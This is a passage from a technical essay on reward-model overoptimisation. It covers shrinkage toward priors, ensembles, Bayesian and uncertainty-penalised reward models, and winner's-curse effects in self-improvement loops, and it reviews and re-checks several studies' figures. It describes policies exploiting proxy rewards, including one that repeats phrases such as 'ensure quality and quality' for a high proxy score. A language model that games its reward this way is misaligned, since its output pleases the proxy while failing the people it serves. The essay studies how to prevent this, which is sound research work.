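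They illustrate dependence with a reward model whose errors average zero at every level of true reward. True rewards follow a standard normal distribution. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and otherwise there is no error at all. This reward model recognises excellent answers perfectly and makes mistakes only about middling ones. Its mean squared error is 2.7, lower than the 4 it would have if every answer had the same noise. But it is much worse for selecting extreme scores:

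| Score | Posterior mean if all answers have errors | Posterior mean if only middling answers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 10.00 | 0.91 |

An excellent answer can score t only if its true reward is t, and the density of such answers falls like $e^{-t^2/2}$ as t grows. A middling answer scores t only if its error is t − V, and the density of such errors falls far more slowly, like $e^{-(t-V)^2/8}$. Nearly all very high scores therefore belong to middling answers.

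Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but direct calculation gives a limit of 1. Among middling answers that score t, the density of V is proportional to

$$e^{-V^2/2}\,e^{-(t-V)^2/8} \;\propto\; e^{-5V^2/8}\,e^{tV/4}, \qquad -1 \le V \le 1.$$

As t grows, the factor $e^{tV/4}$ concentrates the distribution at the top of the range, where V = 1. Their main point still holds after the correction, because the gain from selection has a limit even though every error is normal or zero. With independent errors of variance 4, the gain would have no limit.

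Thomas and Kwa expected real errors to depend on true reward in more than one way. Ambitious plans may vary more in value and be harder to judge, while some very good answers, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. The second pattern, which resembles the example above, is harmless if the developer knows which answers a program has verified, because she can leave those scores alone and shrink the others.

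Dependence between the errors and the true reward can also make selection much worse than a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors have slightly heavier tails for worse answers. A developer who recorded only the errors' mean and variance would miss this, because the mean is zero and the variance is the same at every level of true reward. True rewards have a maximum of 0 and no minimum. The errors follow a power law whose exponent is 5 for the best answers and falls toward 4 for terrible ones. As selection becomes stricter, the average true reward of the selected answers goes to minus infinity.

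Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart’s law*, drop the assumption of independence more generally. If V and X are jointly normal with covariance c, the slope of the posterior mean becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2 + c}{\tau^2+\sigma^2+2c}$$

instead of b. The relation is still a straight line, so it can't produce a rise followed by a fall. The covariance does change how much to shrink. If c = −σ², the slope is 1 and the scores need no shrinkage. A well-fitted regression model has errors like this, because its predictions vary less than the truth does. Shrinking its scores would correct for noise that the model has already allowed for. If c is below −τ², the slope is negative and higher scores mean worse answers from the start. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this possibility by assuming that true rewards vary more than errors.

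They also examine a case in which true rewards are always positive and average 1, and worse answers tend to have larger, power-law errors. As m rises, the average true reward of answers that score above m falls toward zero, roughly in proportion to $m^{-(k-1)}$, where k is the exponent of the power law. With k = 3 and errors of at least 1, answers that score above 100 have an average true reward of about 0.0001. With k = 4, the average is about 0.000001, even though the errors have a lighter tail. The usual advice to prefer light-tailed errors can therefore fail when errors depend on true reward.

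*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point about training with a KL penalty. It splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and the damage depends on how the spurious part varies with true quality. In its two-point example, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward seemed to predict acceptability in the training data.

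### What the prior has to describe

Shrinkage needs only a mean and a variance when errors are normal and independent. Otherwise the developer needs the whole distribution of errors at each level of true reward, including the far tail. She is unlikely to know this in advance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example shows that even small differences between tails can matter under extreme selection.

However, if she ranks answers by score alone, she needs only the posterior mean at each score, because it combines the effects of tails and dependence. She can estimate it by having people grade answers at different scores, with extra grading at the highest scores. In the example with random standard deviations, scoring 40,000 answers would give about 50 above 3.5. If the grades are accurate, those 50 would have an average grade of about 2.1, with a standard error of about 0.2. Straight-line shrinkage would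 predict 3.4, so she could detect the error even with this small sample.

The fitted curve must be allowed to decrease, unlike Landesberg's recalibration curves. The developer will also need new grades as training changes the mix of answers.

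## Does any of this reduce overoptimisation in learned reward models?

Most of the evidence that a prior improves reward estimates comes from tasks where a program checks the answers. Researchers have also tested several corrections on learned reward models, and most of these reduced the fall in true quality from overoptimisation or prevented it over the range tested. Researchers often call these corrections Bayesian, but some average several reward models, some subtract a penalty for uncertainty, and a few pull an estimate toward a prior. Nearly all the measured gains come from averaging and penalties.

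### Ensembles

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their main proxy reward models had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the gold scores. In some runs they flipped 25% of the training labels, because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more. They sampled up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on A100 chips.

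With correct labels, all three ways of combining five reward models avoided overoptimisation in best-of-N, and the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With flipped labels, the gain reached about 75% (the abstract gives 70%). The gold score still eventually fell when responses were selected by the mean of the five scores, but not under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty.

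The mean only averages, while the other two rules also penalise disagreement. With correct labels, the mean did about as well as the others, so averaging probably explains most of the gain in that case. The penalty became important when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two penalised rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it alone. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which greatly lowered the final gold score. Penalising uncertain scores and adding a small KL penalty therefore worked better than using a large KL penalty alone.

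Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during training with flipped labels. The variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently led the policy to favour answers that some models scored too highly. Ensembles of four and five models performed about equally well, and both did better than ensembles of three. The penalised rules still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

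### How much of this normal noise can explain

The simple model with normal errors makes predictions about ensembles that these results can test. Suppose true rewards have variance 1, and each of five reward models adds an independent normal error with variance s. The expected true reward of the highest-scoring answer is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+s}$ for one model and $1/\sqrt{1+s/5}$ for the average of five. Averaging therefore raises it by a factor of

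$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{1+s/5}},$$

whatever the number of answers. The noise variance also determines how often a single model puts two random answers in the right order:

| Noise variance of one model (s) | Pairs in the right order | Gain from averaging five models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 29% |
| 5 | 63% | 73% |

The reward models in the experiment had validation accuracies between 60% and 75%, and the ensembles gained up to about 30% and 75%. I would not rely on the agreement, though it looks impressive.

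The percentages compare gold scores at the end of optimisation, after the single models' scores had fallen, so part of the gain comes from avoiding that fall. They also depend on where zero is set on the gold score's scale. The five models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same data, so their errors can't have been independent. If half of each model's error variance were shared, the gain in the first row would drop from 29% to 12%.

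Two other predictions of independent normal noise also fail. Under such noise, the gold score would never fall as N grows, but it fell for single reward models. The mean would also be the best of the three rules, because when all the errors are normal with the same variance, the average of the five scores contains all their information about the true reward. The spread between the scores would add nothing, so penalising it could only make the choice worse. Yet in the experiment with flipped labels, the mean was the only one of the three rules that overoptimised.

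Disagreement between the ensemble members must therefore carry some information about which scores are wrong. This is encouraging for shrinkage too, because shrinkage needs the same information to change the winner. Coste and colleagues used the disagreement only as a penalty, so their results don't show how well it would work as an estimate of noise variance.

### A Bayesian reward model with an unchanged mean

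Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimated the uncertainty of a single reward model without an ensemble. They trained it with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and adds an adapter, a small set of trainable weights. They then estimated how far the adapter's weights could move before the model fitted its training comparisons noticeably worse.

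Their method, the Laplace approximation, starts from a normal prior on the adapter's weights with mean zero. It takes the trained weights $\hat\theta$ as the most probable ones and approximates the posterior distribution around them by a normal distribution with covariance Σ. The covariance is large in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. For small changes in the weights, the reward of an answer is roughly

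$$r(\theta) \approx r(\hat\theta) + g^\top(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

where g is the gradient, which measures how strongly each weight affects this answer's reward. Since θ is normal with mean $\hat\theta$, the reward is normal too, with mean $r(\hat\theta)$ and variance $g^\top \Sigma g$. An answer gets a wide error bar if its reward depends on weights that the training data left uncertain.

The mean of this posterior distribution is exactly the score that the ordinary reward model gives. Ranking answers by the mean therefore selects the same answer, so it can't have produced any of the reported gain. The gain came from subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the mean.

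Yang and colleagues tested this with a 70-million-parameter proxy, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and the same gold model as Coste and colleagues (Thomas Coste worked on both papers). With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ordinary model's gold score eventually fell. Both penalties gave considerably better results and performed about equally well. An ordinary ensemble also clearly beat the ordinary single model, and an ensemble with the Laplace penalty did better still. For that combination, they assumed that the members' errors were independent, so averaging five equally uncertain members cuts the variance to a fifth. Their formula also leaves out disagreement between the members' scores, so it probably understates the uncertainty.

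The paper's conclusion also claims a benefit in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-N. The paper does show how heavy reinforcement learning against an ordinary proxy can go wrong. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, the trained policy repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this answer 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

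Under the assumptions of the Laplace approximation, the ordinary score in the experiment is already a posterior mean, because the prior on the weights has affected $\hat\theta$. Selecting by that score still led to overoptimisation, which is awkward for supporters of shrinkage. The proof that a chosen answer doesn't disappoint requires a correct prior, and this one was a standard choice made for convenience, not fitted to the quality of real answers. The result therefore doesn't refute the proof, but it shows that using a posterior mean offers little protection by itself. A developer also couldn't simply use $g^\top\Sigma g$ as the noise variance in the shrinkage formula. It measures the uncertainty that remains after the prior has been applied, so she would be counting the prior twice.

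### Priors on a reward model's weights

A normal prior on weights does shrink something, and the simplest case shows what. Suppose a reward model multiplies each feature of an answer by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have independent normal priors with mean zero and variance 1/κ. If the features don't overlap, the posterior mean of a weight is approximately

$$\frac{H}{H+\kappa}$$

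times the value that the comparisons alone would give. Here H measures how much the comparisons reveal about that weight. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a comparison between two answers that differ by one unit in the feature adds at most 0.25 to H, and adds that much when the answers are evenly matched.

With κ at 10, ten evenly matched comparisons would leave the weight at 20% of its unshrunk value, and 4,000 would leave it at 99%. Features that annotators have rarely compared therefore have little effect on such a reward model's scores. Because the amount of shrinkage differs between features, the prior can change which answer ranks first. But a shrunken weight still multiplies the feature, so an answer with an extreme enough value for that feature can get an extreme score.

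Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use a more elaborate prior of this kind. Their reward is a sum over about 1,000 factors:

$$r = \sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k.$$

Here θₖ is how strongly factor k is present in the answer, and Φₖ is the factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. Both are non-negative and have gamma priors that favour values near zero, so that few factors matter for any one answer and unhelpful factors lose their weight altogether. Of the methods tested on learned reward models here, this comes closest to shrinkage, though the priors apply to the factor strengths and weights that make up a score and don't specify how good to expect an answer to be.

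The resulting reward models were more accurate. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 comparisons, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.2% on unseen pairs from the same collection, and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. An ensemble of three ordinary models reached 69.9% and 65.2%. On RewardBench, the new model trained on 1,000 comparisons matched an ordinary one trained on 20,000, which fits the idea that a prior helps most when data are scarce.

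The new model also relied less on length. On a set of pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Accuracy on these pairs rose only 2.7 points from the ordinary model's 33.6%, so the new model still scored the worse answer higher most of the time.

Duan and colleagues report that, in best-of-N sampling with up to 405 answers, choosing answers with the ordinary reward model led to overoptimisation as N grew, while their model's choices stayed in line with the gold score. The gold model was trained on the same collection of comparisons as the proxies, so the gold model and the proxies may share mistakes that the test can't detect.

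It is less clear that the prior caused the improvement. Duan and colleagues gave the prior a weight of only 0.00001 in the training loss. When they reduced the weight to 0.000001, accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7%, about the same as in the main results. They also used a learning rate five times higher for their model than for the ordinary ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the learning rate or from requiring the factors to be non-negative.

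The reinforcement learning results are mixed as well. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models against the new reward model and tested them on eight benchmarks. Several averages in their table don't match the individual scores. When recalculated from those scores, the first model's average rose from 67.5% to 75.0%, a gain of 7.5 points rather than the printed 12. Most of that gain came from two benchmarks, one on trivia and one on reading comprehension, and the average gain on the other six was 0.6 points. The second model's average rose only from 62.1% to 62.3%, and four of the five rival reward models produced higher averages.

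Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers, each with one from the first model before training and one from after. They preferred the trained model's answer in 51% of their judgements and the original's in 31%. This suggests training improved the answers, but it doesn't show that the prior helped, because nobody compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained against an ordinary reward model.

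### Comparing the error bars

Most papers try only one way of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several common ones, including ensembles and Bayesian methods that put a normal prior on a reward model's weights. Researchers usually apply such a prior either to an adapter, as Yang and colleagues did, or to the final linear layer, the simple case worked out above.

One of the ensembles trains several small networks on top of a shared language model. The training loss keeps each network near its own random initialisation, so the networks keep disagreeing about answers that the data provide little information about. The loss also pulls the two scores in each comparison toward opposite sides of zero, which gives the networks a common zero point.

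Each method produces a reward and an interval around it. *RewardUQ* counts a comparison as confident if the two answers' intervals don't overlap. Rewards of 2.0 ± 0.4 and 1.0 ± 0.3 would count as confident, for example. It then ranks the methods by

$$\frac{\text{confident and right}}{\text{right} + 0.2 \times \text{wrong}} - \frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong} + 0.2 \times \text{right}}.$$

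Suppose a reward model gets 70 of 100 pairs right. If it is confident about 35 of its correct answers and 6 of its wrong ones, it scores 0.32. If it is confident about 60 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, it scores only 0.24, because the extra confidence doesn't separate right from wrong well enough. A separate measure checks whether the intervals are calibrated, but very wide intervals pass that check easily. For example, an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true preference probability but gives the developer no information.

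The size and starting weights of the underlying language model had the largest effect on performance. *RewardUQ* suggests that most earlier work, which started from general-purpose language models, would have done better with models already tuned for scoring answers. A developer deciding between a Laplace approximation and an ensemble should probably choose a good base model first.

These comparisons use fixed sets of answer pairs, so they don't measure overoptimisation. An error bar that works on ordinary answers may fail on answers found by searching for high scores.

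### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu and colleagues tested a penalty aimed at those answers. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used a method called curiosity, which gives an agent extra reward for visiting situations that a small network predicts badly. Yu and colleagues instead penalise what the network predicts badly, and call this caution.

A reward model turns an answer into a long list of internal features before it computes a score. Yu and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to reproduce those features for typical answers. On answers like those in its training set, this predictor is accurate. On unusual answers it makes larger errors, and the squared error α serves as the measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

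$$U - \lambda\alpha.$$

This method subtracts a penalty and uses neither an ensemble nor an explicit prior. Training the predictor requires prompts and sampled answers, but no labels.

They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with an open reward model trained on OpenAssistant data. The predictor learned only from answers to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They then tested it on other GSM8K questions, on the harder problems of MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, which covers different kinds of reasoning. The true reward was simply whether the answer was correct. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

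| | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by almost ten points. Much of that gain came from avoiding the fall in accuracy that occurs beyond the best N with the reward model alone. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, so the penalty's advantage at the best N is 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with the penalty as rising steadily with N, but their table shows it falling 1.5 points from its peak.

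The choice of features mattered a great deal. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful predictor reproduced the reward model's features about twice as accurately as the simpler designs but lowered final accuracy from 81–82% to 78–80%, apparently because the predictor could also reproduce the features of unusual answers.

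Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting with linear rewards, caution beats ordinary best-of-N by a margin that grows with N. They concede that the assumptions are strong. Their experiments used one language model and mainly one reward model, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

### When the score is worse than useless

On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward model to the penalty halved the final accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. This can happen because a score that carries no information about the true reward should have a shrinkage factor of zero, but the mixture gave it a positive weight.

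Accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as N increased. If the reward model's scores had been pure noise, the top-scoring answer would have been a random one and accuracy would have been the same at every N, so the highest scores were evidence that an answer was wrong. Even giving those scores a weight of zero would have overestimated the answers. Linear shrinkage with a positive b would have left the ranking, and therefore the 1.7% accuracy, unchanged.

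The success of the penalty alone can also be read as support for an informative prior. Yu and colleagues put scores and unfamiliarity on a common scale and tried different mixtures of the two on GSM8K, from the reward model alone (a weight of 0) to the penalty alone (a weight of 1). If the mixture is $(1-\lambda)U - \lambda\alpha$, as those endpoints suggest, it can be rewritten as

$$m + b\,(U-m), \qquad b = 1-\lambda, \quad m = -\alpha.$$

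This is ordinary shrinkage toward a prior mean that is lower for less familiar answers. The results for different weights then show how much the score deserves to count:

| Weight on the penalty (λ) | Implied shrinkage factor (b) | GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 81.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 79.8% |

On GSM8K, the best of these shrinkage factors is 0.2, so the score helps a little. On the other two tests, the penalty alone beat the mixture, which suggests the best factor there is close to zero. Yu and colleagues likewise expect the best weight on the penalty to be larger when the reward model is less reliable.

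Familiarity does seem to carry information of its own. On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most familiar of 512 answers was right 22.1% of the time. A random pick can't have been right more than 17.3% of the time, because it is the same as best-of-1, and Yu and colleagues included N = 1 in their tests.

Part of the reason may be formatting. The maths prompts asked the model to end with its final number in a set format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long solution first among 1,000 answers, though it reached the wrong number and wasn't in the set format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. In another example, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. Familiar answers may often be the ones that follow the instructions, in which case the penalty would help much less on tasks where every answer is well formatted and some are subtly wrong.

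None of these experiments directly tests shrinking an answer's score. A direct test would fit a prior and noise variances to graded answers, rank new answers by their posterior means, and compare the winners with those chosen by raw scores and by penalised scores. Yu and colleagues' set-up would suit this test because a program can check every answer. A researcher could estimate the chance that an answer is correct from its score and unfamiliarity, allowing the estimate to fall as the score rises. They could then check whether subtracting a further penalty improves the choice.

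BIG-Bench Hard would be the difficult case, since estimates fitted to school maths might lead the researcher to trust high scores there too much. She could detect this by grading the reward model's top choice out of 512 for each of 50 questions. About one would be correct, compared with the eight or nine expected at an accuracy of 17.3%.

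## How wrong can the prior be before shrinkage does harm?

A prior fitted to one kind of task will usually be somewhat wrong for another. Shrinking toward it can still give better estimates than the raw scores, which contain errors too. Simple algebra shows how far off the prior can be before the raw scores become the better estimates.

### The break-even points

Suppose a developer knows both variances but believes that the prior mean is m + d when it is really m. Her estimate is then

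$$(m+d) + b\,(U-m-d) = m + b\,(U-m) + (1-b)\,d,$$

which is the correct estimate plus a constant. The correct estimate's error averages zero and has a mean squared error of bσ², so hers has a mean squared error of

$$b\,\sigma^2 + (1-b)^2d^2.$$

The raw score has σ². Shrinkage is therefore more accurate if (1 − b)²d² is less than (1 − b)σ². Since 1 − b equals σ²/(τ² + σ²), this simplifies to

$$d^2 < \tau^2 + \sigma^2.$$

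The right-hand side is the variance of the scores, so the prior mean can be wrong by up to one standard deviation of the scores. In the 100-answer example, where both variances are 1, the limit is 1.41. A prior mean that is wrong by 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a correct prior and 1 for the raw score.

This limit is generous. If errors average zero, the score of another randomly chosen answer has an expected squared distance of τ² + σ² from m, so using that single score as the prior mean would break even on average. Using the average of four other scores would lower the mean squared error from 1 to 0.625.

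The prior mean can be wrong by even more before shrinkage makes the winner's estimate worse. With normal distributions, the raw score differs from the correct posterior mean by (1 − b)(U − m), and the developer's estimate differs from it by (1 − b)d, so hers is closer whenever |d| is smaller than |U − m|. The highest of 100 scores is about 3.6 above the mean, so the prior mean would have to be wrong by about 3.6 before the winner's raw score was as accurate as the shrunken one. A wrong mean mostly harms the estimates for answers with ordinary scores, which best-of-N doesn't return.

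Now suppose that the mean is right but the developer uses a shrinkage factor b′, between 0 and 1, instead of b. Her error is b′X − (1 − b′)(V − m), with a mean squared error of

$$b'^2\sigma^2 + (1-b')^2\tau^2.$$

This is less than σ² if (1 − b′)²τ² is less than (1 − b′)(1 + b′)σ². Dividing by 1 − b′ and collecting the terms in b′ gives

$$b' > \frac{\tau^2-\sigma^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} = 2b-1.$$

If the noise variance σ² is at least as large as the variance of true rewards τ², any factor strictly between 0 and 1 gives a lower mean squared error than the raw scores. If σ² is smaller than τ², shrinking too much can make the estimates worse than the raw scores, while shrinking too little only loses some of the possible improvement. When τ² is 1 and σ² is 0.25, for example, the correct factor is 0.8, and any factor below 0.6 does worse than the raw scores. A developer who believed that σ² was 1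 would use a factor of 0.5 and raise the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.31.

If the mean and the factor are both wrong, the same steps give

$$b' > \frac{\tau^2+d^2-\sigma^2}{\tau^2+d^2+\sigma^2}.$$

An error in the prior mean has the same effect as extra prior variance, τ². A developer who doubts her prior mean can therefore assume a larger τ², which makes her shrink the estimates less.

### When a wrong prior changes the choice

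If all the answers share the same prior mean and shrinkage factor, an error of d in the mean adds (1 − b)d to every estimate and doesn't change the ranking. It can still mislead a developer who compares the winner with something outside the batch. In the 100-answer example, the winner's true reward averages 1.77. If the prior mean were too low by 2, her estimate would average 0.77, and she might wrongly send a standard reply worth 1 instead.

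A wrong common mean can also change the ranking if the scores differ in reliability, because it shifts the estimates for less reliable scores more. The earlier answers A and B had scores of 3.0 and 1.6, noise variances of 3 and 0.25, and, with a prior mean of 0, posterior means of 0.75 and 1.28. If the developer instead assumed a prior mean of m′, the estimates would be 0.75 + 0.75m′ and 1.28 + 0.2m′, and A would rank above B for any m′ above about 0.96.

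Wrong beliefs about reliability are more likely to lead to a bad choice. Suppose the developer believes that A's noise variance is 0.25, the same as B's. A's score then shrinks only to 2.4, so she chooses A. She expects a true reward of 2.4 but gets 0.75 on average, 0.53 less than B would have given.

But she would have chosen A from the raw scores too, so her mistaken shrinkage only failed to help. She does worse than she would with the raw scores only if she distrusts the score of the better answer. If A's noise variance were really 0.25 and she believed it was 3, she would pick B, worth 1.28 on average, over A, worth 2.4.

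Larger batches soften such mistakes, because there are other good answers to choose from. In both cases below, the developer picks from 100 answers whose true rewards have mean 0 and variance 1:

| Actual noise variances | What the developer believes | Average true reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 for half, 0.25 for the other half | The truth | 2.0 |
| 3 for half, 0.25 for the other half | All the same | 1.2 |
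| 3 for half, 0.25 for the other half | The two halves swapped | 1.1 |
| 1 for all | The truth | 1.8 |
| 1 for all | 0.25 for half, 3 for the other half | 1.6 |

Swapping the labels is only slightly worse than ignoring reliability, because the noisy answers already tend to rank highest on raw scores. In the last row, the developer in effect discards half of the batch and picks the best of the remaining 50. The potential gain from correct beliefs about reliability is much larger here than the potential loss from wrong ones.

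The table assumes that both halves contain equally good answers. If the half she distrusts contains nearly all the good ones, as it might when correct answers are written in an unusual style, the loss could be much larger. A wrong prior mean for one class of answers has a similar effect. With the same shrinkage factor b for every answer, an answer from a class whose mean is overestimated by d can outrank one that scored up to d(1 − b)/b higher. When d is 1, that margin is one point if b is 0.5 and a quarter of a point if b is 0.8.

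### A prior in a self-improvement loop

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested priors on systems that repeatedly choose between options with noisy scores. In each of up to 20 generations, a language model writes four new versions of its own instruction. The system scores each version on a small set of questions and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance.

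The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The scores are test accuracies, not the outputs of a learned reward model. U is accuracy on the small set, V is accuracy on the task as a whole, and X comes from which questions are in the set. Hu and Tang approximated V by accuracy on 600 other questions, which the loop never used.

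Shrinkage corrected the winner's lead over the other new versions well. The prior mean here is the average measured gain of the four versions, and the shrinkage factor is the usual one with τ² replaced by s², the variance of their true effects, and σ² replaced by e², the variance of each version's measurement error. The loop can estimate both variances from its records of which questions each version answered correctly. With 16 questions, the winners' measured leads averaged 5.0 points too high. Shrinking them brought their mean within 0.6 points of the mean on the 600 questions. The correction was less reliable for a single run, where the estimated factor had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

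Deciding whether to accept the winner takes a stronger prior, because estimating whether it beats the current instruction depends on how good rewrites usually are. After the first rewrite, most later ones made the instruction worse. Only 4% to 39% improved it, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points depending on the model and task.

If rewrites have a mean effect of μ and independent errors, the posterior mean is positive only when the measured gain exceeds

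$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

For example, the prior for later Banking77 rewrites had a mean of −4.6 points and a standard deviation of 5.1. If the noise variance per question is 0.1, a rewrite tested on 16 questions needs a measured gain of about 11 points, or two more correct answers than the current instruction. With 256 questions, a gain of 0.7 points would be enough.

Hu and Tang took these priors from pilot runs in which they had scored every version on a large set. They first tested the resulting rule on isolated decisions, with fresh questions each time. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the rule with the prior did 0.77 points better. It helped mostly by accepting changes less often, in 8% of decisions compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. About 59% of the changes it accepted were harmful, almost the same share as for greedy acceptance.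 With 128 questions, its advantage shrank to 0.08 points.

A prior from the wrong source still helped somewhat in these tests. With 16 questions, a prior taken from the other model on the same task beat greedy acceptance by 0.88 points per decision, and one taken from a different task beat it by 0.60. These figures cover different combinations of models and tasks, so they don't show that a borrowed prior is better than a matching one. The prior from a different task did no better than an ordinary significance test, which needs no pilot, so its benefit seems to have come almost entirely from making decisions more cautious in general.

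### Why the prior failed over whole runs

Across 32 pairs of complete runs with 16 questions, the rule with the pilot prior ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1). The 95% interval is −4.3 to 0.1, so the overall deficit could be due to chance. On GSM8K, where the prior was based on a single pilot run, the rule ended 5.7 points below (standard error 1.6), which is harder to attribute to chance. GSM8K accounts for about two thirds of the overall deficit. On Banking77, the rule did slightly better than greedy acceptance.

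Under the GSM8K prior, later rewrites had a mean effect of −2.8 points and a standard deviation of 7.6. With the same noise per question, the formula above requires a gain of only about 3 points for acceptance, less than one question out of 16. After the first generation, the rule would therefore have accepted nearly everything that greedy acceptance would. In total, the rule accepted 15 changes, nine of them harmful, while greedy acceptance accepted 16, seven of them harmful. The prior evidently gave little protection, but this doesn't explain why the rule did worse than using no prior.

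The rule also used the wrong prior mean in some situations, because it had one prior for the first generation and another for all later ones. On TREC with the smaller model, rewriting the original one-sentence instruction gained 5.6 points on average in the pilot, while later rewrites lost 9.4. If the rule rejected the first four versions, the next four were still rewrites of the original sentence, but the rule applied the later prior, which had a negative mean. Hu and Tang also acknowledge that their estimate of s² subtracted too much noise, which made the shrinkage factor too small.

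A loop can instead learn the prior from its own history, but that history contains little data. In an earlier test on TREC, with 64 questions and three runs per rule, this version gained 11.6 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang attribute the smaller gain to an unreliable estimate of s² from a handful of rewrites.

Even with a prior that described rewrites perfectly, an instruction that won partly through luck would keep its inflated score in the next comparison, because the loop uses the same questions in every generation. Suppose the current instruction's true accuracy is 60%, but it answered 12 of the 16 questions correctly, or 75%. A new version with a true accuracy of 65% has to answer at least 13 correctly to replace it. If the new version's luck is independent, this happens only 13% of the time. With 16 new questions for both, the better version would score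 higher about 54% of the time.

Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It acts like a hidden acceptance threshold, so greedy acceptance may already be stricter than it looks, and a prior then makes it stricter still. Lock-in also breaks the posterior mean's assumption that the error in a measured gain averages zero, because the luck in the current instruction's score is subtracted in every comparison.

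The measurements fit this explanation. After 11 to 20 generations, the current instruction's score was inflated relative to the original instruction's by 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. When a loop with 16 questions replaced an instruction it had selected, it overstated the gain by 5.2 points, while a model that assumed fresh questions predicted an overstatement of 9.7. Hu and Tang do not claim that lock-in caused the difference, because new versions may share some of the current one's luck.

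Drawing new questions in every generation did not solve the problem in the one setting tested. The loop accepted twice as many changes, a larger share of them were harmful, and it gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence, with only three runs per method, but it makes sense if most rewrites are harmful, because fresh questions remove the hidden threshold that is greedy acceptance's only protection.

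### Shrinking the reported gain or measuring it again

Hu and Tang also compared ways to estimate how much a whole run had improved the instruction. The loop can report the gain on its own questions, shrink each accepted gain, or test the first and current instructions on questions it has never used for selection. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points:

| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
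|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own score | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Shrunken gains | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 64 fresh questions | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 fresh questions | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection questions, the loop overstated its gain by 10.8 points on average. Shrinkage reduced this to 0.7 points without more data, but it removed too much on TREC and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. Testing both instructions on 64 fresh questions estimated the gain much better and took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget, though 16 fresh questions were enough to match shrinkage.

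In the last column, with 256 selection questions, the loop's own score was already fairly accurate, and shrinkage made it slightly worse. The break-even formula shows that this can happen because smaller errors in the shrinkage factor do harm when scores are more reliable. Even 128 fresh questions did not improve on the loop's score, which was based on twice as many.

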